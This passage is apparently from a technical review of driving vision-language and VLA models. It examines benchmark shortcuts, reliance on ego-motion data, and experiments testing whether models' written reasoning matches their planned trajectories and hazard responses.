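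In some other tests, models relied more on the images. In *DriveAction* (2025), all models did best with both visual and language information and worst with neither. Given neither, GPT-4.1 generally chose to stop and wait at intersections. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests knowledge of regional driving rules, found that three stronger models lost 11–17 points without the image but only 1–4 points when it was corrupted. They apparently used the rough layout of the scene more than details such as signs and lane markings. The accuracy of an older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, hardly changed in any condition.

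Current models use images in general VQA. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which isn't about driving, GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the image and 54.3% without it. Whether a model can decline to answer also matters. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) allows "abstain" as an answer. Without the images, Gemma-4-12B abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions that it could have answered with them. A model that guesses when every option is a definite answer may therefore stop guessing when it can abstain.

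### Driving questions in 2025 and 2026

Newer tests are harder to pass by guessing, and models still have trouble with questions that matter for driving. *DriveQA* (2025), modelled on the written test for human drivers, found that even models trained on its material struggled with complicated right-of-way questions.

Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six open models 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The best model scored 78.3% on questions about bad weather. To detect a habit of answering "yes" or "no", they calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no". Moondream, with two billion parameters, got 76.0% of the "yes" questions right and 46.5% of the "no" questions, so at a crossing it would be prone to report a pedestrian who isn't there. SmolVLM got 43.8% and 85.8%,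 so it would be more prone to miss a pedestrian.

Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear images. On average, the models changed their answers in 29.2% of cases. Some of these changes were wrong, and the ideal rate is well below 100% because some answers should stay the same, such as whether there is a traffic light. The results for negated questions are easier to interpret. In the weather test, five of the six models scored between 36.6% and 52.2% on these questions, and Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. Random guessing would score 50%. If a model gives the same answer to "should the driver stop?" and "should the driver not stop?", a passenger can get opposite advice depending on the phrasing.

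*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can distinguish things that affect the car from things that are merely visible. In its example, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian by the crossing would matter only if he stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models, Cosmos-Reason2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Human checkers found errors in under 1% of a sample of the reference answers, so errors in those answers can't explain many of the model's mistakes.

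Older question sets are less reliable in this respect. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a vision-language model for driving, many reference answers in existing driving VQA sets cannot be inferred from the images. Its developers therefore chose their benchmarks partly for annotation quality. When the images don't support the reference answer, a model can do well only by guessing or by having learned the annotators' habits.

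### Answers from the model that drives

When GPT-4o answers questions about a car that another network is driving, its answers are useful for cross-checking, as separate captions are. But its answer to "why is the car slowing down?" is a rationalization, even if it gets a perfect score.

Ding and colleagues train Hint-AD on two kinds of reference answer that can conflict. If UniAD misses a pedestrian, the alignment tasks reward a count that leaves the pedestrian out, but NuScenes-QA requires a count that includes the pedestrian because its answers come from human annotations. A higher NuScenes-QA score can therefore mean that the text describes the street more accurately but is less faithful to the information the planner has.

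A driving VLA's answers may not reflect how it plans a trajectory. Largely the same network can do both, but it may use different information for each. Training a model to drive can also make its answers worse. Alpamayo 1.5 is built on Cosmos-Reason2, yet it scored 36.9% on *CausalDriveBench*, 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason2 and worse than random choice. Formatting may explain some of the gap, since replies that the scoring program couldn't interpret counted as wrong.

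Across the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction. UniDriveVLA had the smallest trajectory error on the recorded scenes, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. When the prompt described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, UniDriveVLA's error rose to 2.90 metres.

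DriveLM-Agent connects its answers to its driving more directly. It adds its earlier answers to later questions, then computes the trajectory from the image and its final answer about behaviour. On nuScenes, the version that used all the linked answers predicted the behaviour correctly in 57.5% of cases and had an ADE of 1.74 metres, compared with 61.5% and 1.39 metres for the version without them. On Waymo recordings, which neither version had trained on, the linked answers helped slightly, lowering the ADE from 2.76 to 2.63 metres. The answers evidently affected the driving but did not always improve it. The DriveMind training experiments raise similar doubts about written reasoning.

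What-if questions offer a stricter test of a model that drives. *CausalDriveBench* comes close to such a test, with 1,000 reference trajectories for changed scenes. But those trajectories represent what a car should do, so they can't show whether a model's answer correctly predicts its own plan. To test that, an engineer could ask the model whether it would still brake without the pedestrian at the crossing, then erase him from the images and have the same model plan again. If the model answers "no" but its new plan still brakes, the answer was wrong about the plan, even if every human judge would have accepted it.

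## Training experiments that remove the reasoning or the camera images

Besides erasing a pedestrian from the images given to a finished model, researchers can withhold an input during training, so that the model has to learn to drive without it. If a model trained without written reasoning plans as well as one trained with it, good planning on that test doesn't require the reasoning. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a series of driving models in this way in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. Leaving out the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the camera images, made almost no difference to the planned paths.

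### The DriveMind data

Song and colleagues first built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 examples taken from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded drives. *NuPlan* (2021) lists 1,500 hours of driving from four cities. They chose nuPlan over nuScenes because it includes details needed to reason about traffic, such as traffic light states and speed limits.

Each DriveMind example contains images taken at the same moment by eight cameras, and text with the car's current speed, its positions and speeds over the past three seconds, the speed limit, and a point to head for on the next stretch of road. The model has to write its reasoning and then a trajectory for the next three seconds, with a position and speed every 0.2 seconds. The team could delete any one of these parts without changing the others.

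GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning that the models learned from. It was given the images, the annotated positions of nearby objects and the path the driver later took, and was told to write as if it were predicting that path. People reviewed 5,000 examples and sent back only two, so the descriptions are probably accurate, but the reasons were again written with the outcome already known.

In one published example, a car's sideways velocity can be predicted closely from its recent values alone. The car is following a gentle left-hand curve at a hotel pick-up area. Over the past three seconds its sideways velocity has gone from −1.27 to −0.85, −0.45 and now −0.10 metres per second, where positive means left. That is an average change of 0.39 each second. Continuing the trend gives 0.29 after one more second and 0.68 after two, and the recorded values were 0.28 and 0.63. A model can get this close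 without detecting the curve. GPT-4.1's reasoning for the example also includes the car's recent changes in velocity.

### Scores with and without each input

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each combination of inputs and tested it on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. These are the results over three seconds, with both scores out of 100:

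| Training and input | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, ego and navigation data | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no past positions and speeds | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
| The same, without current speed either | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
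| The same, without navigation either | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

The first three rows are nearly identical. The model with reasoning and images had slightly fewer collisions, but the difference is small enough that it could be chance. LLaVA-1.6, another open model, had a higher collision rate with reasoning and images (3.05%) than with neither (2.09%). A version of OmniDrive trained on the same data also scored about 92 to 93, and fell to 57.32 and 79.69 without ego and navigation data.

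Removing the images made little difference in difficult scenarios either. In those that Song and colleagues class as hard, such as turns and lane changes, the model without images scored 91.53 in open loop and the full model scored 91.31. One of the 14 scenario types, in which the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, is similar to our crossing. There the full model scored 95.27 in closed loop, and the model without images, which could not have detected any pedestrian, scored 95.06. Presumably the car's speed was enough to indicate that it was stopping or had stopped.

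Even a perfectly careful driver would do badly under the conditions in the lower half of the table. Images from a single moment don't show how fast a car is moving, and nobody could plan the next three seconds well without knowing that. Removing the current speed accounts for the largest drop, 25 points in open loop. In turns, a model without navigation data also has to guess where the driver was going. Song and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that the models depend on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the models use the speed improperly. The third row is much better evidence of a shortcut, because a model without images can't respond to other road users.

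### Why driving blind scores so well

The scoring rules explain part of this result. For the three-second open-loop score, a planned path counts as a miss only if some point on it is more than six metres from the recorded path. The average and final errors each lower the score only if they exceed eight metres. In the first section, two models planned the approach to a crossing. After three seconds, one had entered the crossing and the other had stayed well short of it. Both were within three metres of the recorded driver, so both would get full marks for position.

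The closed-loop score drops to zero if the car causes a serious collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Otherwise it is a weighted average of scores for driving in the right direction, time to collision, keeping to the speed limit, progress and comfort. The score doesn't check for red lights, so running one lowers it only if the car then collides or nearly collides with other traffic. The other vehicles don't react to the car, and three seconds is little time for a wrong plan to have consequences.

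Researchers had found similar shortcuts before anyone added written reasoning. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a simple network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners with perception, with an average error about 20% lower. Li and colleagues, whose network without images was described earlier in this report, concluded that better datasets and measures were more urgent than higher scores on nuScenes. VAD had hardly needed its images, but setting its speed input to zero raised its error by more than 800%, according to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025).

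That paper also shows a way to reduce the reliance. Its planner, AdaptiveAD, processes the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining them. AdaptiveAD had the lowest average error on nuScenes among the planners compared, and its closed-loop scores stayed higher and steadier than VAD's when the team disturbed the speed input.

Switching from nuScenes to nuPlan doesn't remove the problem. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that on nuPlan, getting better at predicting the recorded path can make a planner worse at driving, and vice versa. In its example, a rule-based planner that follows the centre of the lane gets a low open-loop score because the human driver took a different line. A learned planner starts well but extrapolates its errors in simulation and eventually leaves the road.

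*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, which are fast and require few resources, and attributes their problems to the choice of scenes and measures. The DriveMind results fit this view fairly well, since neither open-loop nor closed-loop tests detected that the images were missing, so switching to closed-loop testing was not enough to fix the problem.

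Removing perception can make a driving model fail almost completely on a test that requires it to finish a route. In *AppleVLM* (2026), a model scored 59.2 with all its inputs and 2.6 with language alone, and its route completion fell from 67.1 to 3.2. Removing only the camera images roughly halved the score, to 29.8. These figures come from a different model with different inputs, but they make it unlikely that the blind Qwen model could drive across a town.

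### Attention and reinforcement learning

Song and colleagues also measured attention weights while a Qwen model was producing its trajectory, and calculated what share went to each part of the preceding text and images:

| Source | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Ego and navigation data | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Written reasoning | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

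The attention figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. The reasoning gets a larger share of attention than the ego and navigation data in two of the three layers, and nearly a fifth of the attention in the last. Some information from the images may also reach the trajectory through the reasoning, since the images received 11.52% of the final layer's attention while the model was writing the reasoning. As with the attention maps of 2018, the weights don't prove whether an input influenced the output.

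Song and colleagues next tried to create the missing link with reinforcement learning. They used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and was also used to train Alpamayo-R1. Two rewards measured how close the planned positions and speeds were to the recorded ones, and a third checked that the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. Applying GRPO to the model already trained on reasoning lowered its three-second scores slightly, to 92.25 in open loop and 91.74 in closed loop.

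Without the earlier training, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's open-loop score from 31.50 to 77.84. When the team repeated the run without ego and navigation data, the score was only 27.84, which the paper describes as a collapse well below the original model. That description fits the open-loop score and the collision ratio, which doubled to 20.41%, but the closed-loop score rose from the original model's 36.99 to 55.44.

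None of these rewards depended on what the reasoning said, so it isn't surprising that the path didn't come to depend on the reasoning. In a later run, the team added a reward for mentioning the things in the scene that mattered to the decision, such as traffic lights and nearby pedestrians. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the next test showed that they still responded strongly to false speed data. This reward, too, was given for correct descriptions whether or not the path followed them. NVIDIA's agreement reward for Alpamayo-R1 does compare the text with the path, but Song and colleagues did not test a reward of that kind.

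### Changing the speed or the past path

In a test that needs no further training, Song and colleagues gave trained models slightly false data about the car's motion. They left the images unchanged and added a sideways component to the stated speed, usually 10% of the car's forward speed. They argue that a model that relies on the scene and its reasoning should largely ignore the error.

At 10 metres per second, the false component is 1 metre per second. Over three seconds, a car really drifting at that rate would end up 3 metres to the side. The team divides the actual shift of the path's endpoint by this expected shift:

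ratio = shift of the endpoint / (sideways speed × time)

A ratio of 0 means the false figure had no effect on the model's output, and 1 means the output shifted by exactly as much as the figure implied. Song and colleagues report a ratio of 2.17 for a 10% offset. In our example that is 2.17 × 3, about 6.5 metres, which is enough to put the car in another lane. The measured shift was 5.89 metres, presumably lower because the cars in the test drove at various speeds. For the two models rewarded for mentioning the right objects, the ratios were 1.99 and 1.61.

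The paper's original, stricter criterion counted any shift of more than about half a lane as a strong sign of shortcut learning. At 10 metres per second, a model that simply relied on its speed data would fail. The ratio is fairer, but values around 2 are still worrying. A likely reason is that sideways speed in recorded drives usually marks the start of a turn or lane change, so the models continue the manoeuvre. A planner could have detected that the figure was inconsistent with the car's past positions and its place in the lane.

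In one published case, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians around. Given the false speed, the model still correctly wrote that the car should stay where it was, but its planned path followed the altered number and swerved to the side.

In the second test, Song and colleagues kept the current speed but mirrored the past path, so a car that had come from the left seemed to have come from the right. Both models they tested, OmniDrive and the Qwen model after reinforcement learning, consistently reversed the direction of the planned manoeuvre. The Qwen model often still generated correct reasoning for a left turn while planning a right one, so its text would have misled a passenger about which way the car was about to turn.

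### Is the reasoning only a by-product?

From these results, Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. They suggest that, under current training, models produce written reasoning as a by-product of learning to answer in the required form, and derive the path mainly from the ego and navigation data. They note that GPT-4o shows the same disconnect without any driving training, so larger models won't necessarily avoid it.

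Manalu and colleagues object that comparing models trained with and without reasoning doesn't show whether any one model's path depends on what it writes. A model that brakes because it wrote about a pedestrian can score the same as one that writes nothing and brakes because the car is already slowing. Equal scores show that reasoning is unnecessary on this benchmark, but not that a model trained to use reasoning doesn't use it.

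The objection applies more to the comparison in the table than to the tests on trained models. A revised version of the paper adds experiments that replace a trained model's reasoning or images. When the team paired the ego and navigation data with images of a completely different scene, the models still scored well on planning. Together with the mirrored paths, this is good evidence that these models' paths follow the car's motion when it conflicts with the scene. It is weaker evidence about ordinary driving, where the text, images and motion usually agree.

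The models also limit the conclusion. Song and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that they tested few model families and nothing larger than about seven billion parameters apart from GPT-4o. All the models wrote the path as text, and their prompts included speed data in nearly the same format as the answer. A language model can easily learn to copy and extend those numbers. Alpamayo's separate action expert may behave differently. The order of training doesn't seem to matter. When the team first trained a model to write reasoning and then trained the planning on that model's own text, the scores were 91.64 and 91.45, and they again fell steeply without ego and navigation data.

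### Results that point the other way

In some training experiments, models produce better trajectories when they write something first. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports that a model that first states its intended actions does better than one that outputs only a trajectory. Training the model to check and revise those actions improves the trajectory further, with the largest gains in difficult scenes. Part of the gain comes from naming the action without giving a reason for it, as in NVIDIA's own results for Alpamayo-R1.

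According to *AdaThinkDrive* (2025), reasoning often takes extra time in simple scenes without improving decisions. Its model learns when to reason by comparing the paths it produces with and without a reasoning trace. It scored 90.3 on NAVSIM, another planning benchmark, 1.7 points above the best model without language, and took 14% less time than a version that always reasoned. If most scenes are simple, an overall average can hide a benefit in the harder ones. This doesn't fully explain the DriveMind results, because reasoning didn't help in the hard scenarios there either.

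Tang and colleagues, who cite the DriveMind study for the weak link between text and action, suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model could learn from the explanations and later drive without writing them. DriveMind's results don't support this, because the model trained without reasoning planned just as well as the one trained with it.

Knowledge about the scene can still improve a plan when the system is forced to act on it. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a rule that rejects paths contradicting stated facts scored 3.6 points above its control when the facts came from maps and annotations. That difference was statistically clear, unlike the one for facts written by the vision-language model. A trained network's failure to benefit from a description therefore doesn't mean the description was useless.

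The most direct counterpart to the DriveMind comparison uses a released model. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, let Alpamayo 1.5 write its reasoning and then removed only that text from what the action expert receives. They also tried giving the text half its normal influence:

| Influence of the reasoning | Open-loop error compared with normal | Closed-loop scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
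|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% lower | 243 of 300 | 21 |
| Half | 10.3% lower | 254 of 300 | 10 |
| Normal | – | 252 of 300 | 13 |

The model planned slightly better without its reasoning when its plans were compared with the recorded paths. But when it drove for ten seconds in simulation without it, it passed nine fewer scenes and caused eight more collisions. Each scene was run only once per setting, so chance could account for much of this difference. Still, a developer would remove the reasoning based on the first test and keep it based on the second.

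Removing the text also can't show whether the model responds to the text's meaning or only to its presence. Testing that requires replacing the text with text that has a different meaning. The first such results for Alpamayo 1.5 conflict. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the model's path in simulated scenes moved in the direction indicated by the new text, but the path didn't change in the one scene that *CausalDriveBench* used for this test.

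## Experiments that edit the reasoning or the scene in trained models

Researchers test whether a trained model's path depends on its reasoning text or on an object in view by changing only that text or object and having the model plan again. Two studies from October 2026 did this. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the reasoning of four driving VLAs and erased objects from their camera images. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues put obstacles in front of a simulated car and measured how much its plan changed.

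### Five edits to the text

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They also tested AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded events from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset. Each model first wrote its own reasoning. The team then replaced the text that stated the decision, kept the images, ego history and random seed the same, and had the model compute the trajectory again. If the original text at the crossing were "Stop to yield to the pedestrian", the five edits might look like this:

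| Edit | Replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No text | |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | A row of full stops |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | "Speed up, the pedestrian has left the crossing" |
| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | "Nothing is in the way, so keep your speed" |
| Swap | A decision the model wrote for another scene | "Accelerate to keep up with the car ahead" |

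The deletion and filler edits test whether the model needs any text, and the other three test whether it responds to the meaning. But rewording can shift a path slightly even when the meaning stays the same. The team therefore had a language model paraphrase each original text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect in each scene. If a mistake moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the mistake's effect counts as 0.6 metres.

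Some models' paths also move more readily than others', whatever the cause. To get a scale for each model, the team blanked its camera images and measured how far the path moved. For Alpamayo 1.5, the average displacement was 3.28 metres with blank cameras and 0.639 metres with a mistake in the text, after subtracting the paraphrase. The effect of the mistake was therefore 0.639 / 3.28, or 19.5%, of the effect of losing the cameras. These are all the results on that scale:

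| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

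Removing text changes the outputs of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Adding a mistake to the text moved ORION's path no further than paraphrasing it did. The result is surprising for AutoVLA, which generates its reasoning and action tokens as one continuous sequence. This direct connection evidently doesn't ensure that the model uses the text's meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning move its path, but deleting the text has almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. This is probably because the action expert can derive the same decision from the images and ego history, so accurate text adds little, while false text conflicts with the other inputs and changes the path. If so, the car would plan much the same path without the text in ordinary driving, where text and images usually agree. Seo and Joa's open-loop result, a change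 of only 3.3% after they removed the reasoning, fits this explanation.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The percentages alone don't quite establish that for Alpamayo 1.5, because 19.5% doesn't mean that the model followed a fifth of the instruction. If an edit changes "nudge left" to "nudge right" and each nudge is half a metre, a model that followed the edit fully would move only one metre from its original path. Blanking the cameras could easily move it further. It would be more informative to compare the measured displacement with the displacement that fully following the edit would produce. A car should also resist false text when its cameras show a pedestrian, so a small response isn't always a fault.

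### Erasing the object that the model named

For the image test, the team erased the object a model had given as its reason. Software located the object in every camera view and followed it from frame to frame, and people corrected the outlines. An image editor called ObjectClear filled in the background and removed the object's shadows and reflections. In a trial with five annotators, its edits had averaged 4.61 out of 5, well ahead of two other editors. The team discarded edits that left a clue, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

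The models' new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. At the crossing, that would rule out a model that writes "a pedestrian is waiting" whenever it detects painted stripes. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, yet the planned path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this mismatch but do not report how often it occurs.

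This test left the ego history unchanged, so if the car had already begun to move over for the truck, the model still received that movement as input after the truck was removed. An unchanged path may therefore mean that the model was continuing the car's earlier motion, which the truck could have caused.

### Stated direction and planned direction

The team also checked unedited outputs, using every scene in which a model's text committed it to going left or right. It compared the stated side with the side on which the planned path ended:

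| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

Alpamayo 1.5's text predicted whether its path would go left or right about as well as a coin toss. The typical endpoint of its "left" paths was 0.01 metres from that of its "right" paths, compared with 7.06 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

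AutoVLA's text predicts the direction of its path very well, but rewriting the decision in the text barely changes the path. A match between text and path is therefore weak evidence that the text causes the path. Presumably the images and driving instructions determine both the text and the path.

Bends in the road could explain much of Alpamayo's poor result. Manalu and colleagues judged which side the car moved towards only by the sideways position of the path's endpoint, and a road that curves right moves the endpoint right even if the car moves left within its lane. Over a distance s, a bend of radius R shifts a car sideways by about s² / 2R. At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path is 64 metres long, so a bend with a radius of two kilometres shifts the endpoint by 64² / 4,000, or about one metre. That would cancel a one-metre nudge, even on a road most people would call straight.

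*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a case of this with Alpamayo 1.5. The model wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin was sticking into its lane. The lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, and the endpoint measure would count this as a contradiction. Relative to the lane's centre, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as the model had described.

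For small nudges, the endpoint measure can't distinguish the effect of road bends that go left or right at random from a complete disconnect between text and path, because either would push agreement toward 50%. The measure works better for turns at junctions, which move a car many metres sideways. The 7-metre separation suggests that AutoVLA's sample contains many such turns. The text edits don't have this problem, because both paths in each comparison follow the same road.

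Yu and colleagues' labels suggest that Alpamayo 1.5's text and path agree more than 46% of the time. They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and path in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and annotators judged each pair using the video and a view from above. They first set aside 50 pairs whose reasoning was unreliable. In 43 of those, the text relied on something that the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was really in the next lane. So although the reasoning stops mentioning objects once they are erased, it still often misdescribes the scene. Of the remaining 100 paths, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. This rate isn't directly comparable with Manalu and colleagues' figures, because the team chose the pairs for variety and included braking and following as well as sideways moves.

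Paths that were inconsistent with the reasoning text were unsafe more often (seven of 26) than consistent ones (two of 74). Yu and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to check whether the text and path agree. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, given only the path's raw coordinates, the program caught 18 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 15 consistent pairs. When the judge also received the car's position relative to the lane, the program caught 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged four consistent pairs. In that setup it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. These results are reasonable support for using reasoning traces as a cross-check, at least for a car with a detailed map.

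### Perceiving a hazard without braking enough

A model can also name a danger correctly and still drive into it. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible requirements for a safe response, which they call availability, authority and sufficiency:

- **Availability** means that information about the hazard can be recovered from the model's internal representation of the images. At the crossing, some pattern in those numbers would have to differ depending on whether the pedestrian is there.
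- The hazard has **authority** if adding or removing it, with everything else fixed, changes the planned path enough.
- **Sufficiency** concerns the part of the model that generates the path, which must be able to produce a safe stop when it receives the necessary constraint directly.

A model has what Cercola and colleagues call a perception-action binding gap if the first and last requirements hold but the hazard has too little authority. They tested Alpamayo 1.5 for this gap without changing its parameters.

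The main scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, has an otherwise identical twin without the obstacle. A linear classifier given the model's visual representation could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.998. This means that it would rank a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the paths that Alpamayo 1.5 sampled for the obstacle scenes entered the patch of road that the obstacle covers. At six further sites with a different layout and appearance, the figure was 65.0%.

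Some of these paths were unavoidable. At 8 metres, most of the planned paths braked nearly to a stop but still reached the obstacle, and for a car or truck at that distance there may be no room to stop at all. The classifier's success shows only that the information exists, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge, and the rest of the model may not use it.

The team next turned a stopped car, 8 metres ahead, from facing along the lane to facing across it. The share of reasoning traces with an instruction to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%. However, the distance the self-driving car planned to cover increased by only 0.41 metres, whereas a passenger reading the traces would have expected a very different plan.

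That result may not reflect a fault in the model. Many plans at 8 metres were already close to a stop, which left little room for stronger braking. A broadside car also takes up less of the lane's length. If the 8 metres are measured to its centre, turning it leaves a larger gap in front of it, so driving slightly further could be reasonable. Cercola and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence because the rotation changes the images as well as the text.

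On 120 recorded clips, they also removed or replaced one input at a time. Removing the ego history changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and inserting the reasoning from another clip changed it least. In a further 120 clips of unusual events such as roadworks, removing the ego history had about 12 times the effect of blanking the cameras. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement. As in the DriveMind experiments, the large effect of ego history is partly to be expected, because it includes the car's speed. But given this result, blanking the cameras may have only a modest effect on braking, so the 19.5% of that effect that Manalu and colleagues report could be very small.

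Another comparison used 273 real situations with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance had a rank correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and only 0.009 with the distance to the object. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for them. A careful human driver's plan would also depend mainly on speed in those situations.

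### Driving on in simulation

A model that brakes too little in one plan could still correct itself as it gets closer. Cercola and colleagues tested this in closed-loop simulation, using 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives. They placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in each scene and let Alpamayo 1.5 replan repeatedly. The share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have required only gentle braking, at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s².

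Because an inserted vehicle might look artificial, the team ran a stricter test with a vehicle already in the reconstruction. In one version the vehicle drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had really occupied. In 24 of the 38 scenes, the car had to brake to avoid a collision. Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second more when the other vehicle stopped than when it drove on, but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24. It never hit the vehicle that drove on. This is the best evidence in the study that the hazard has too little influence on the model's driving, because the model responded a little and had enough time to stop.

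### Guidance during sampling

To test sufficiency, the team supplied the missing constraint while the model was generating its path. Guidance adds a correction to each of the steps by which Alpamayo's action expert turns noise into a plan:

new plan = old plan + the model's own step − η × ∇E

E is a penalty that is large when the unfinished plan would carry the car beyond a safe stopping point. Its gradient ∇E gives the direction in which the penalty grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. The safe distance is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus the sum of half the obstacle's length, the length of the car in front of its rear axle, and a buffer. With illustrative values of 20, 2, 4 and 1 metres, the car may travel 13 metres. A plan that covers 18 metres overshoots by 5 metres, so the correction shortens it a little at every step. The model's parameters stay the same,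 and the calculation adds only 3.8 milliseconds.

Supplying the obstacle's exact position reduced the share of paths entering its footprint from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the further sites. The remaining cases at the original sites were all at 8 metres. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to zero. Alpamayo 1.5's path generator can therefore produce a safe stop, which supports the diagnosis of a binding gap.

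It is much less complete as a repair. In the closed-loop test, the simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position, and the guidance was always on. The car avoided every collision by being very cautious, usually keeping more than 18 metres from the stopped vehicle. A real car would have to estimate the distance itself and decide when to apply the guidance.

Cercola and colleagues tried to get both from the model's own visual representation. In CARLA, a small network that preserved the position of each image feature reduced the footprint figure at the further sites from 65.0% to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% with exact positions, without shortening the plans for empty roads. But the method failed on the reconstructed drives. Even after retraining on the new images, it was better at telling vehicles from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead, so a car with this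 trigger could brake for ordinary traffic.

Used as a trigger alongside a basic visual detector, the reasoning trace raised the share of hazards caught from 71% to 87%. With the better detector, it helped little, adding only 0.9 percentage points to that share while raising the false alarm rate by 16.7 points.

Guidance also doesn't make the explanation faithful. Suppose the trace reads "stop for the car ahead", and the guided car now stops. The text describes the action correctly, but the added penalty caused the stop, and the car would have stopped even with different text.

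### Why the studies disagree about the text

The studies agree that a correct account of the scene is no guarantee of a matching path. They disagree about how far the text can move Alpamayo 1.5:

| Study | Change to the text | Setting | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | A different decision | 349 recorded events | 14.5% to 19.5% of the effect of blank cameras |
| Cercola and colleagues | Reasoning from another clip | 120 recorded clips | Smallest effect on planned distance of any input tested |
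| Nguyen and colleagues | A reason to brake | Empty simulated road | 0.35 to 0.39 m shorter after two seconds |
| *CausalDriveBench* | Contradictory reasons | One scene | None |

The difference comes partly from the edits. Manalu and colleagues made sure the new text called for a different decision, whereas reasoning from another clip may well contain the same decision, since cars keep their lane and follow traffic most of the time. *CausalDriveBench* found no change even with some of the other inputs masked, but that result comes from a single scene and can't outweigh results from hundreds.

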